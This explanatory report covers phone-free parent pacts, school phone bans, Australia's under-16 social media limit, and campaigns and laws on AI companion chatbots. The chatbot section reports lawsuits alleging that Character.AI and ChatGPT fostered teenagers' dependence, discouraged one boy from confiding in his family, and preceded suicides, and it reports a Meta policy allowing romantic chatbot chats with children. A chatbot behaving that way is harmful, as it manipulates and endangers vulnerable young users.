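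Only 38% of families at the school had registered for the pact by June 2026, so many more were delaying than had signed. The school wasn't unusually rich. Smartphone Free Childhood's *Cunningham Hill Infant and Junior Schools, St Albans* puts eligibility for free school meals there at 15.5%, above the average for high-uptake schools. But the school had exceptional support, because the heads led the local campaign and each year group had a parent ambassador who kept other parents to the pact.

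The school also barred phones from its premises, but the head of schools, Matthew Tavender, told Bancroft that he had not heard one ring there in ten years. The trouble came from outside school, especially from WhatsApp groups with up to 90 members, and staff dealt with the results on Monday mornings. Tavender says pupils now play and talk more. SFC reports that complaints about WhatsApp, which used to arrive throughout the summer holidays, stopped in the first summer. These accounts come from people who want the campaign to succeed, and some parents may not have told a disapproving school that they had bought a smartphone.

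### Measured effects on mental health

Veramendi, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, published the first statistical evaluation of a pact in July 2026. He compared the 329 primary schools where at least 20% of families had signed with schools where fewer than 5% had. He set the 20% threshold at half of Cunningham Hill's level.

He measured children's needs in two ways. The first is the number of pupils whom schools record as having social, emotional and mental health needs, a category that covers anxiety, behaviour problems and ADHD. The second is the number of children near each school who receive Disability Living Allowance, a state benefit, for a psychiatric condition. Government caseworkers, not schools, decide who receives the benefit.

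The pact schools were richer and had less recorded need to begin with, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Veramendi therefore used a matched difference-in-differences design. He paired each pact school with three low-uptake schools of similar size, poverty and recorded need in 2021–23, and compared how much need changed in each group after the campaign began in February 2024. For example, if need rose by 10 pupils per 1,000 in the matched schools and by 7 in the pact schools, he would estimate that the pact reduced need by 3 per 1,000. The design assumes that without the pact, need would have changed by the same amount in both groups. No test can prove this, but need did change similarly in both groups in 2019 and 2020, years he had not used for matching.

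| Outcome in high-uptake areas | Change compared with matched areas | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Needs recorded by schools | −8.2% | −13.9 to −2.6 |
| Child psychiatric disability claims | −6.0% | −9.4 to −2.7 |
| Claims at ages 5–10 | −8.7% | −13.4 to −4.1 |
| Claims at ages 11–15 | −3.9% | −7.8 to −0.1 |
| Placebo: autism recorded by schools | +0.5% | −6.0 to 7.0 |
| Placebo: claims for developmental conditions | −2.2% | −6.0 to 1.7 |
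| Placebo: adult depression | +0.6% | −0.4 to 1.5 |

In absolute terms, the reduction in schools is about 3 pupils per 1,000, or less than one child in an average school of 280. The reductions were larger in the second year than in the first, and larger for girls than for boys. Where only a tenth of families signed the pact, recorded need was about 3% lower.

The placebos are outcomes that a phone pledge should not affect, so they would probably have fallen too if pact areas had simply been getting healthier or claiming less of everything. Veramendi also tested a false start date for the campaign, February 2022, and found no effect in the school data. In another test, he treated 200 random sets of schools with hardly any signatures as if they had adopted the pact, and none showed a fall in claims as large as the real one.

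### How much to credit to phones

Published criticism of the study is hard to find five months after it came out, so its own tables are the best material for testing it. SFC supplied the sign-up data but had no role in the analysis. Veramendi had no outside funding, though he thanks an SFC founder and Cunningham Hill's executive head for comments.

Parents who sign pacts are more engaged than others, and engagement may help children in other ways. Veramendi answers that engagement could explain his results only if it began to matter in 2024, affected mainly children under 11 and reduced only the mental health outcomes. This argument rules out a general advantage of having engaged parents, but not other changes the campaign prompted, such as stricter bedtimes, less gaming or more outdoor play. Any benefits from those changes would still be effects of the movement, but they would not show that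 smartphones had caused the harm.

School records are open to a different objection, which is that staff may record fewer problems because they expect fewer. Cunningham Hill Schools' *Smartphone Free Campaign* tells parents that smartphones harm behaviour and mental health, and staff who believe this may expect problems to fall once the phones have gone. Veramendi replies that the same staff recorded no fall in autism. But teachers have more discretion over emotional and behavioural needs, so their judgement could shift on those alone. His stronger reply is that disability claims, which schools don't decide, also fell. But parents fill in the claim forms, so the claims data are not wholly independent of the people who signed the pact.

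The school result also depends more on the method than the fall in claims, which held up under all three methods. Two alternative methods gave reductions of 1.7 and 2.0 pupils per 1,000 instead of 2.9, and in both cases the margin of error included zero. However, the test with a pretend 2022 start showed a fall in claims of 1.2 per 1,000, more than a third of the estimate for the actual start date, which suggests that pact areas were already drifting away from the others. When Veramendi compared behavioural with developmental claims inside the same areas, which cancels out any drift common to both, the pretend effect vanished and a smaller effect remained for the actual start date.

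The timing is harder to explain. Claims were already 4% lower in 2024, but that figure averages counts from February, May, August and November, and only the November count came after SFC launched the pact in September. Veramendi dates the effect from the start of the movement in February, and some parents may well have begun delaying phones before they could sign. But delaying a child's phone in March would hardly have changed the number of disability claims by May.

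He did not observe who owned a phone, so his estimates measure the effect of living in an area where many parents signed, whether or not they kept to the pact. He argues that the true effect on children who went without phones is larger, and calculates that new behavioural awards at ages 5–10 may have fallen by about 40%. That seems too large for phones alone to explain, since Ofcom's figures show that only about a third of children that age have a smartphone. Even if every family in these areas had delayed getting a smartphone, having one would need to nearly triple a child's chance of an award, unless phones also harm classmates who don't have them.

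Together, the tests make it likely that something improved in these communities relative to similar ones, but they don't show how much of the improvement was due to phones. The claims data also contain almost no cases of anxiety or depression, the conditions central to Haidt's argument. Dated sign-ups for each school year and a survey of who owns a phone would allow a much better test.

Two years of data also can't show whether a pact survives the move to secondary school at 11, when most British children have phones. In the invented example, suppose a class of 30 in which every family has kept the pact joins a year group of 180 in which everyone else has a phone. Delaying is then worth −4.4 to each of those families. In April 2025 parents in St Albans hoped to lobby secondary heads, and in March 2026 the heads of 58 Surrey secondary schools backed a county-wide letter asking families to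 delay.

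## What school phone bans and Australia's age limit have done

Parent pacts reach only the families who sign them, while school phone bans apply to every child in a school and Australia's age limit applies to every child in the country. Researchers have now evaluated the bans and the age limit.

### Phones in schools

SMART Schools, a 2025 study by Victoria Goodyear and colleagues, compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools. Twenty of the schools barred recreational phone use, and ten allowed it at certain times or in certain places. Pupils at the stricter schools scored 0.48 points lower on a mental wellbeing scale that runs from 14 to 70, but the uncertainty range was −2.05 to 1.06, so there may be no difference. They used their phones for about 40 minutes less during school hours, but there was no reliable difference over a whole weekday. Pupils may have made up the time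 at home, or 40 minutes may have been too little to detect in a total of several hours. The study compared schools at a single point in time, so it could miss a benefit if the schools with the worst problems had adopted the strictest rules.

The economist Sara Abrahamsson used a stronger design in Norway, where middle schools introduced bans in different years. In a 2024 paper, she compared changes at schools after their bans with changes at schools that had not yet banned phones. Girls' visits to specialists for psychological symptoms fell by about 60%, and their grades rose by 0.08 standard deviations. Bullying fell by about 0.4 standard deviations among girls and boys, but boys' mental health did not measurably improve. It is hard to attribute a 60% fall to a few phone-free hours a day, and schools that ban phones may also be acting against bullying in other ways. But the gains in grades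 came mainly from schools where pupils had to hand in their phones or leave them at home, as one would expect if phones were the cause.

David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large urban district in Florida after the state's 2023 phone law. Every school there had to comply at the same time, so they compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose at first, especially among Black pupils, and began to fall back after a year. Test scores rose by about one percentile point in the second year. Unexcused absences fell, which may explain much of that gain.

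The largest American study, which Hunt Allcott, Thomas Dee, Angela Duckworth and colleagues published in 2026, covers schools across the country that adopted lockable pouches, one of the strictest kinds of ban. Phone use in these schools fell substantially. In the first year, disciplinary incidents rose and pupils' wellbeing fell, but wellbeing improved later. The average effect on test scores was close to zero, and the researchers found no effect on attendance or online bullying.

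These results differ partly because the bans differ. Some schools that count as restrictive only ask pupils to keep phones in their bags. But enforcement can't be the whole explanation, since the pouches were strict and barely changed test scores. Timing matters too, because an evaluation of the American schools that stopped after one year would have found more punishment and little benefit. The studies also used different measures. Visits to specialists reflect the few children in serious difficulty, while a wellbeing scale averages everyone, so a ban that greatly helped a small group could reduce specialist visits but barely change the average wellbeing score.

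Phone use outside school probably limits what any of these bans can do for mental health. Cunningham Hill's trouble with WhatsApp groups, for example, began outside school. School bans reduce phone use at school, which teachers may value for its own sake, but on present evidence they are a weak way to improve teenagers' mental health, unless the Norwegian result holds up elsewhere.

### Australia after three months

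Australia's age limit is meant to cover the hours when school rules don't apply. eSafety, the regulator that enforces the limit, is also evaluating it, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its academic partner. It surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and a parent of each in November and December 2025, then surveyed about a quarter of these families again in March and April 2026. The main analysis in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) covers the 803 children in the second survey who were still under 16.

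| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who think most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who think those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
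| Parents who worry that their child will be left out | 27.7% | 28.4% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who support the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |

Use fell less than account ownership partly because the law forbids accounts, and anyone can watch YouTube without one. About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not afterwards. Most of them kept using a restricted platform without an account, and only 3% of the whole sample went from having an account to using no restricted platform. Snapchat use fell from 31.5% to 27.9%, but TikTok and Instagram use did not reliably change.

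Most children who kept their accounts did not need an elaborate workaround. Of these children, 50.2% said at least one platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18.2% said an age check had got their age wrong. Fewer said that a parent had helped them (10.9%) or that they had used a VPN to hide their location (7.4%).

This before-and-after comparison has no group of similar children outside the law, so other changes could have affected the figures. The first survey ran into the start of the summer holidays, while the second took place in term time. The children were also about four months older in the second survey, and older children use social media more, so the law's true effect may be slightly larger than the figures suggest.

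### Why parents reported a bigger fall

An earlier survey of parents made the law look more successful. The eSafety Commissioner's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 in late January and early February. Based on their answers, the share of children with accounts had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%, a drop of more than a third, compared with a fifth in the children's survey.

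The two surveys give similar figures for the period before the law, so the gap between them comes mostly from what people said about the period after it began. Parents answered once and had to remember what accounts their child had before December. Some may not have known that an account had survived, or may not have wanted to admit it. The later survey makes it more likely that some did not know, because a third of the parents whose children had used social media were unaware of it. Parents also answered only six or seven weeks after the law took effect, before some children had started using social media again.

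The children's survey counted an account only if the child had used that platform in the past four weeks. This rule should have lowered its figure, so it can't explain why the figure was higher. Children can misreport too, but they know which accounts they have, so their answers are more reliable.

### Two smaller studies

Barnes and colleagues, who found most under-16s still on restricted platforms, also tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing teenagers just below 16 with those just above it. They reasoned that the two groups differ in little except their legal position. But their analysis of daily use included only 87 teenagers close enough to their 16th birthday. They estimated that the law had cut the chance of daily use by 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a cut of 92 points to a rise of 83, which is compatible with almost any effect. The comparison would also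 miss some of what campaigners hope for, because if 15-year-olds left together, their 16-year-old friends would have less reason to stay, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

Their raw figures suggest a possible effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. The University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) calls for longer evaluations, since effects on wellbeing take time to appear. The team planned to survey the same teenagers again in December 2026.

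A study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that month used later data, from July 2026, and found much the same. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Of these, 57 had lost an account and 60 had been asked to verify their age, but 105 had kept or created at least one account. Their daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in February 2024.

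With 136 people, the share who still had an account (77%) could be off by about seven points either way even if the sample were random, but the finding that most kept access is safe. The finding that use had not changed is much less certain, because it compares two small groups of different teenagers more than two years apart. If use had been rising in the meantime, the law could have held it down without the researchers seeing a fall.

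### What would count as success

Australia's age limit had some effect on children's social media accounts but very little on their use. The eSafety survey found no change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing, and 65.4% of the children said the law had made no difference to them. Most of the children hadn't left social media, so these results aren't evidence that leaving does no good.

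Changes in what children and parents think is normal are more encouraging for the campaigners. The share of children who believe everyone their age is on social media fell by 11 points, while actual use fell by about four, and fewer parents felt they had to give in because others had. Haidt says this pressure keeps families trapped, and it eased somewhat before most accounts had gone. But parents' worry that their own child would be left out did not fall. The regulator also cautions that publicity about the law, the court cases against the platforms and other countries' plans may have caused the shift, in which case it could fade as the news does.

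Whether a changed norm changes behaviour may depend on how many children leave social media. A University of Chicago working paper on the Australian ban, cited by an expert to Britain's Science Media Centre, uses data on 746 teenagers. Channel Kindness' *The Social Media BAN-wagon*, a second-hand account of the research, says that about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying and that teenagers wanted as many as two-thirds of their peers to stop before they would consider it. If those figures are right, compliance could rise well above a quarter and still persuade few of the remaining teenagers to stop.

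This weakens the government's main defence. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that ministers compared the law to minimum drinking ages. Teenagers break those laws too, and few people would repeal them for that reason. But a drinking age still protects the teenagers who obey it, whatever their classmates do, while a girl who obeys the social media law when three-quarters of her year do not may lose her group chats and gain little. The comparison also assumes that somebody checks ages, and a pub that never asked half its young customers their age would be in trouble with the licensing authority.

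The ministers' other reply, that the platforms have been slow, has better support. Half of the children who kept accounts said they had not been asked their age, so the platforms can hardly have been doing all they could. In Ammon News' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work*, the communications minister, Anika Wells, accuses the companies of stalling to discourage other countries from passing similar laws. The companies deny this and say they have followed official guidance on checking ages. Each side could be partly right, since the regulator's guidance let platforms choose their own methods and some accounts already listed a false age.

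Critics point out that the checks are easy to get round. After Instagram removed Clemmie, a 15-year-old quoted in The Queenslander's *‘I went from 15 to 53’* (2026), she got back in by scanning her mother's identity document. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, said in Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference* that the law had made no meaningful difference to the time teenagers spend on high-risk sites. The study he was discussing doesn't contradict him, but it was too imprecise to establish his claim.

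The fall in parents' awareness is a more serious objection, because a child who hides her account may also hide what happens to her on it. The eSafety Commissioner found this fall only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. Some parents may have assumed that the law had worked, or the publicity before the law may have made them unusually alert during the first survey.

So far there is less evidence that children moved to smaller, less careful platforms. The share of children using Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using BeReal, a photo-sharing app, rose from almost zero to 2.2%, or about 18 children in the sample. Daily messaging rose much more, from 40.5% to 52.3%, although the school holidays may account for part of that. Children did not report using AI chatbots more often.

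### Fines, and a second law

By the end of March 2026 the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June Albanese said that too many children were still on social media and that the ban was too easy to avoid (South China Morning Post, *Australia PM*, 2026). That month his government announced that it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026). Parliament passed the increase in September and gave the regulator stronger powers to demand companies' internal documents. The Queenslander reports a new maximum of A$109.2 million, probably because the law sets fines in units whose dollar value has since gone up.

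The tougher penalties may have had some effect. Smalley (2026), in *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts*, reports Meta's total for Facebook and Instagram from December 2025 to November 2026, which had doubled since around the time the maximum fine rose. The increase is the best evidence for the government's claim that pressure is working. But Meta chose what to publish, and the number of removed accounts is a poor measure of how many children have left. For example, Instagram banned Clemmie's account, but she created a new one, and her schoolmate Eva got back in by scanning her face.

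On 9 December, a day before the law's first anniversary, the regulator announced its first penalty, a fine of A$364,000 against TikTok. Geo News' *Australia hits TikTok with first fine over social media ban* (2026) reports that the fine was for failing to hand over documents about compliance. The regulator has not yet penalised any company for letting under-16s keep accounts. According to Stanciuc's *Wells calls TikTok’s eSafety fine a ‘shot across the bow’* (2026), TikTok can pay without admitting liability, which would end the documents case. The regulator has obtained thousands of documents from platforms since September and is preparing court action, so larger cases may follow.

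In its last sitting week of 2026, parliament also passed a digital duty of care law, which a parliamentary inquiry had recommended in 2024. Online services will have to protect children from content that glorifies extremism, crime or eating disorders, and let users switch off algorithmic feeds. Fines could reach billions of dollars. The Greens, who had rejected the age limit, supplied the votes to pass the law after the opposition raised concerns about free speech.

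Hannah Jarman, a researcher at Deakin who doubted the age limit from the start, thinks the duty of care is the better approach. It doesn't take effect until November 2027, and it will give the same regulator a harder job, because judging whether a company has done enough to keep eating disorder content away from a 13-year-old takes far more evidence than seeing whether she has an account, and the companies hold most of that evidence. Clemmie and Eva thought the new law might make social media safer but said they would probably leave the algorithm on.

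The campaigns won a minimum age of 16 for social media after about eight months in 2024. Two years after parliament passed it, the only penalty issued had been over paperwork. Campaigners could put pressure on Albanese, but they could not find out why Instagram had accepted a 53-year-old's identity document from a 15-year-old. Until September 2026, the regulator also had weaker powers to make Instagram explain. Parliament had required companies to take "reasonable steps" without defining them, which helped the bill pass quickly but postponed the hardest argument, over what those steps should be.

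Parents have had little part in that argument. In the eSafety Commissioner's survey of parents, 1.9% of those whose child had lost an account said this was because a parent or carer had reported the child to the platform, while 26.6% said that they or the other parent had closed the account. Parents could have closed accounts without a law, though perhaps not as easily.

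## Parents' campaigns about AI chatbots

Australia's age limit applies to services where users interact with one another, so it leaves out AI chatbots. By the time it took effect, American parents whose children had died were already campaigning about chatbots. They worried most about companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed or used for ongoing personal or emotional conversation. Some companies build products for this purpose, but a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can become a companion if a teenager confides in it every night.

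### The families who sued

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented personalities. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. Her lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defective product, much as the parents who sued Snap had argued about its speed filter. Section 230 was less of an obstacle than in the social media cases, because no other user had written the messages. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the messages as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed.

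Garcia settled with all the defendants before the case reached a jury, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported by ABC 17 News. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, the station reports. The parties did not immediately publish the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The families' law firm and Character.AI promised to keep working together on young people's safety, but by October the company was bankrupt. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both the lawsuits over children's deaths and the company's trouble earning revenue. Meta has survived far more lawsuits, so the lack of revenue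 probably mattered a good deal.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to rely on it as a confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family. In November 2025 OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

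More suits followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another mother's case against OpenAI. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that also worked on Garcia's case, announced three more, one over the death of a 15-year-old. That same week eight state attorneys general sued the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but shared lawyers and long passages of text, and that many of their claims echo those Meta had settled in August. This approach had just worked against Meta, so the attorneys general did not need the parents' example.

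### What the companies changed

On 16 September 2025 Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who did not give her name told a Senate subcommittee what had happened to their children. Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired the hearing. Most of the changes that companies made for young users came within weeks of it:

- On 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it launched at the end of the month. They let a parent who links accounts with a teenager set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress.
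- On the day of the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would build a system to estimate users' ages and give under-18s a more restricted ChatGPT.
- On 29 October, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before.

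This order of events is better evidence of influence than most of what campaigners can show for social media, where companies took years to respond. But the press and regulators were also putting pressure on the companies. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta policy that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and on 11 September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protected young users. Character.AI also took a year after Garcia sued to close its chats to minors, though it added milder protections in the meantime. The company seems to have responded more to a lawsuit combined with the threat of a law than to a lawsuit alone.

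The changes have familiar weaknesses. The age limits depend on guessing who is under 18, and platforms in Australia have often guessed users' ages wrong. Parental controls leave families to do the work, and parents can't link to an account they don't know about.

### Which proposals became law

| Measure | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Companies must respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind users that they are talking to a machine | In force since November 2025 |
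| California's SB 243 | Similar duties, plus reminders to take breaks and limits on sexual content for minors; people harmed by a breach can sue | In force since January 2026 |
| California's AB 1064 | A ban on companion chatbots for children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | A ban on companion chatbots for minors, with age checks | Introduced in October 2025, not passed |
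| Senate Commerce Committee package (federal) | Privacy safeguards for children and accounts that let parents manage chatbot use | Approved by the committee in August 2026, not passed |
| New York's S 9051 | A ban on companion chatbots for under-18s | Passed by the legislature in June 2026, subject to the governor's approval |

Garcia campaigned for SB 243, which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 13 October 2025. On the same day he vetoed AB 1064, saying its terms were so broad that it might stop minors from using chatbots altogether. The two bills divided campaigners much as the under-16 ban later did in Britain. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, preferred AB 1064 and withdrew its support from SB 243 after late amendments weakened the bill.

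Eight months later, New York's legislators went further and voted unanimously to ban companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Tech Times, *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns of a patchwork of state laws. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) attributes the states' activity to inaction by Congress.

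McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that companies are trying to word these bills so that some of their main products are exempt. Meta's support for app-store laws served its interests in a similar way. Exemptions matter more for chatbots, because a law that covers only products sold as companions would miss ChatGPT, the product in the Raines' case. McQue also interviews Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

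In August 2026 the Senate committee approved the chatbot proposals together with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reports that the package would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to offer "family accounts". Being grouped with KOSA gives the chatbot measures experienced sponsors, but also exposes them to the dispute between the Senate and the House over KOSA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to both KOSA and the federal plans for chatbots, and Mullin (2026) argues against one of the chatbot bills on its behalf in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

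Britain's Act of April 2026 lets ministers restrict children's use of chatbots as well as social media, but the regulations that reached parliament in December would not cover an app on which a child talks only to a chatbot. The government had also said in February that it would bring every chatbot under the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules deal with the worst material but don't limit how attached a child can become to a chatbot.

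Lawmakers seem to have moved faster on chatbots than on social media, though the comparison depends on the starting point. New York passed its companion law in May 2025, seven months after Garcia sued, and California passed SB 243 five months later. Ian Russell began speaking publicly about his daughter Molly in January 2019, and Britain did not pass its Online Safety Act until October 2023. But California passed its design code for children a year after Frances Haugen's disclosures, about the same time it took to pass SB 243 after Garcia's suit. The two chatbot laws also require much less of companies than an age limit does, which makes them easier to pass. The clearest difference is in how long children had been using the products. Instagram was more than ten years old when the first state limited minors' accounts, while Character.AI had been open to the public for less than three years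 when New York acted.

### Old allies and new ones

One reason for the speed is that many of the people involved had done similar work on social media. Garcia's main law firm is Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center, and Bergman has represented families against Meta and Snap. Blumenthal sponsored both KOSA and the GUARD Act. Fairplay, which helped bereaved parents lobby for KOSA, now campaigns on AI in schools. Campaigners also reused the argument that companies knowingly design harmful products.

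The newer groups focus mostly on classrooms. Kelly Clancy, a mother of three in Brooklyn, founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces because she couldn't find the information parents needed. Her group joined a coalition seeking an AI moratorium in New York City's schools. AIM Coalition's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* (2026) lists climate campaigners, a teachers' group, racial justice organisations and local socialists among the coalition's members, along with older parents' groups that work on class sizes and pupils' privacy. This alliance is much more left-wing than the one in Washington, where Hawley and Marsha Blackburn are among the parents' most useful allies.

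### State laws and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the provision.

Child-safety advocates influenced this vote mainly through Blackburn. She had agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate, on a five-year version that exempted child-safety laws. Campaigners and other critics pointed out that the exemption would not protect a law that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and that companies could claim this of almost any rule. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She said, much as parents' groups had been telling her, that Congress could not block the states until it had passed protections such as KOSA.

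The margin is weak evidence of how much parents mattered, because once the compromise collapsed the moratorium was lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republican governors, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and about 40 attorneys general had objected to losing their powers. Musicians in Blackburn's state, Tennessee, wanted to keep a law against AI imitations of their voices. Without the parents, the moratorium might still have failed, though more narrowly.

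Supporters of pre-emption have since made an exception for child safety. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing officials to challenge state AI laws. It also called for a federal law to override them, but said the proposal should leave child-safety laws in place. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more and more despite the order.

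By then the White House was offering to support KOSA, federal age verification and a law on digital replicas if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill with a three-year pre-emption of state AI laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

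The offer shows how valuable the parents' cause has become to politicians, but it gives campaigners a difficult choice. Parents who have asked for KOSA since 2022 could get it by giving up state powers that produced the first chatbot laws and that other parents may need. Congress had not accepted the trade by late November, when EPIC, a privacy group, was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

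### New York and Los Angeles schools

On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York's pause lasts one school year and covers nearly 600,000 children, from nursery classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade. Its schools will also bar companion chatbots in every grade (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Up to 50,000 high school pupils can use approved tools in supervised pilots, and there are exceptions for disabled children and those learning English. Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils, also for a year.

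Both districts had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but within months officials were moving towards allowing it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Few organised parents defended the restrictions then, and New York's coalition formed only in autumn 2025.

New York is one of the better-documented cases of parents changing a policy. In March 2026 the city's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, issued draft guidance that left most decisions about pupils' use of AI to teachers, and the coalition rejected it the same day. In April it rallied at City Hall on the day Fairplay called for a national pause (Class Size Matters). Nearly 100 people then spoke against AI at a meeting of the city's education panel. By June more than 4,000 people had signed a petition for a two-year moratorium, and seven of the parent councils that advise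 the city's school districts had passed resolutions supporting one, according to campaigners writing in City & State (2026). Clancy writes in *A Week Inside* that her coalition then met Samuels and gave him the petition. He admitted that month that the draft had "missed the mark". In July he told principals to stop buying software, and in September he announced the pause.

Samuels had met the people demanding the change before he rewrote the policy, and he said he had heard parents' concerns (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). He also had other reasons to rewrite it. More than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in classrooms (Taitt, *No AI until high school*), and the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, belongs to the socialist organisation whose technology group had joined the coalition. Parents helped create some of that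 pressure, and it seems unlikely that the city would have abandoned its own draft so quickly if nobody had complained.

Parents' role in the Los Angeles ban is less certain. The ban surprised the school board and parents, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026). Members of Schools Beyond Screens, a parents' group that had been pressing for limits, came to a committee meeting to ask for restrictions and had to rewrite their speeches on the spot to thank officials instead. New York's announcement earlier that day may have influenced the timing.

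In the New York petition, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and its allies draw their main lesson from phones, calling the school phone ban an overwhelming success that came "ten years too late". Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former teacher, made the same comparison in the city's announcement, saying that "we took too long" to respond to social media and smartphones. The evidence on phone bans is much more mixed than the petition suggests, but the comparison was persuasive because many adults regret having waited.

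The campaigners did not get all they wanted. Their petition asked for a two-year pause in every grade, while Fairplay and more than 250 experts and groups want a five-year pause (Fortune (2026)). Clancy told Education Week (2026) that the policy would not significantly change conditions for the city's children. Others think Los Angeles went too far, and EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found mixed reactions among experts and pupils. Neither district controls what children do on their phones at home, where most of the conversations in the lawsuits took place, so even a strict school ban would do little about the harm that Garcia and the Raines describe.

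### Few cases and disputed causes

The public case against chatbots rests on a small number of deaths, and the settlements did not establish whether a chatbot caused any of them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in December 2025, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, about two-thirds of the teenagers who died by suicide would still have used one, and some would have told it how they felt. A parent who found those messages would reasonably be horrified, but the messages alone could not show that the child would have lived without the chatbot.

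The families have chat logs, a kind of evidence that most parents in the social media cases lacked. The logs show what the chatbot wrote to a particular child, so a court can judge whether a reply was dangerous without relying on average effects across many children. That may be enough to show negligence. Proving that the replies caused a death is harder, especially if the child was already unwell, as Setzer was by his family's account.

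Research on the wider effects is at an early stage. In a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with nearly 1,000 people in 2025, the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. They were also all adults.

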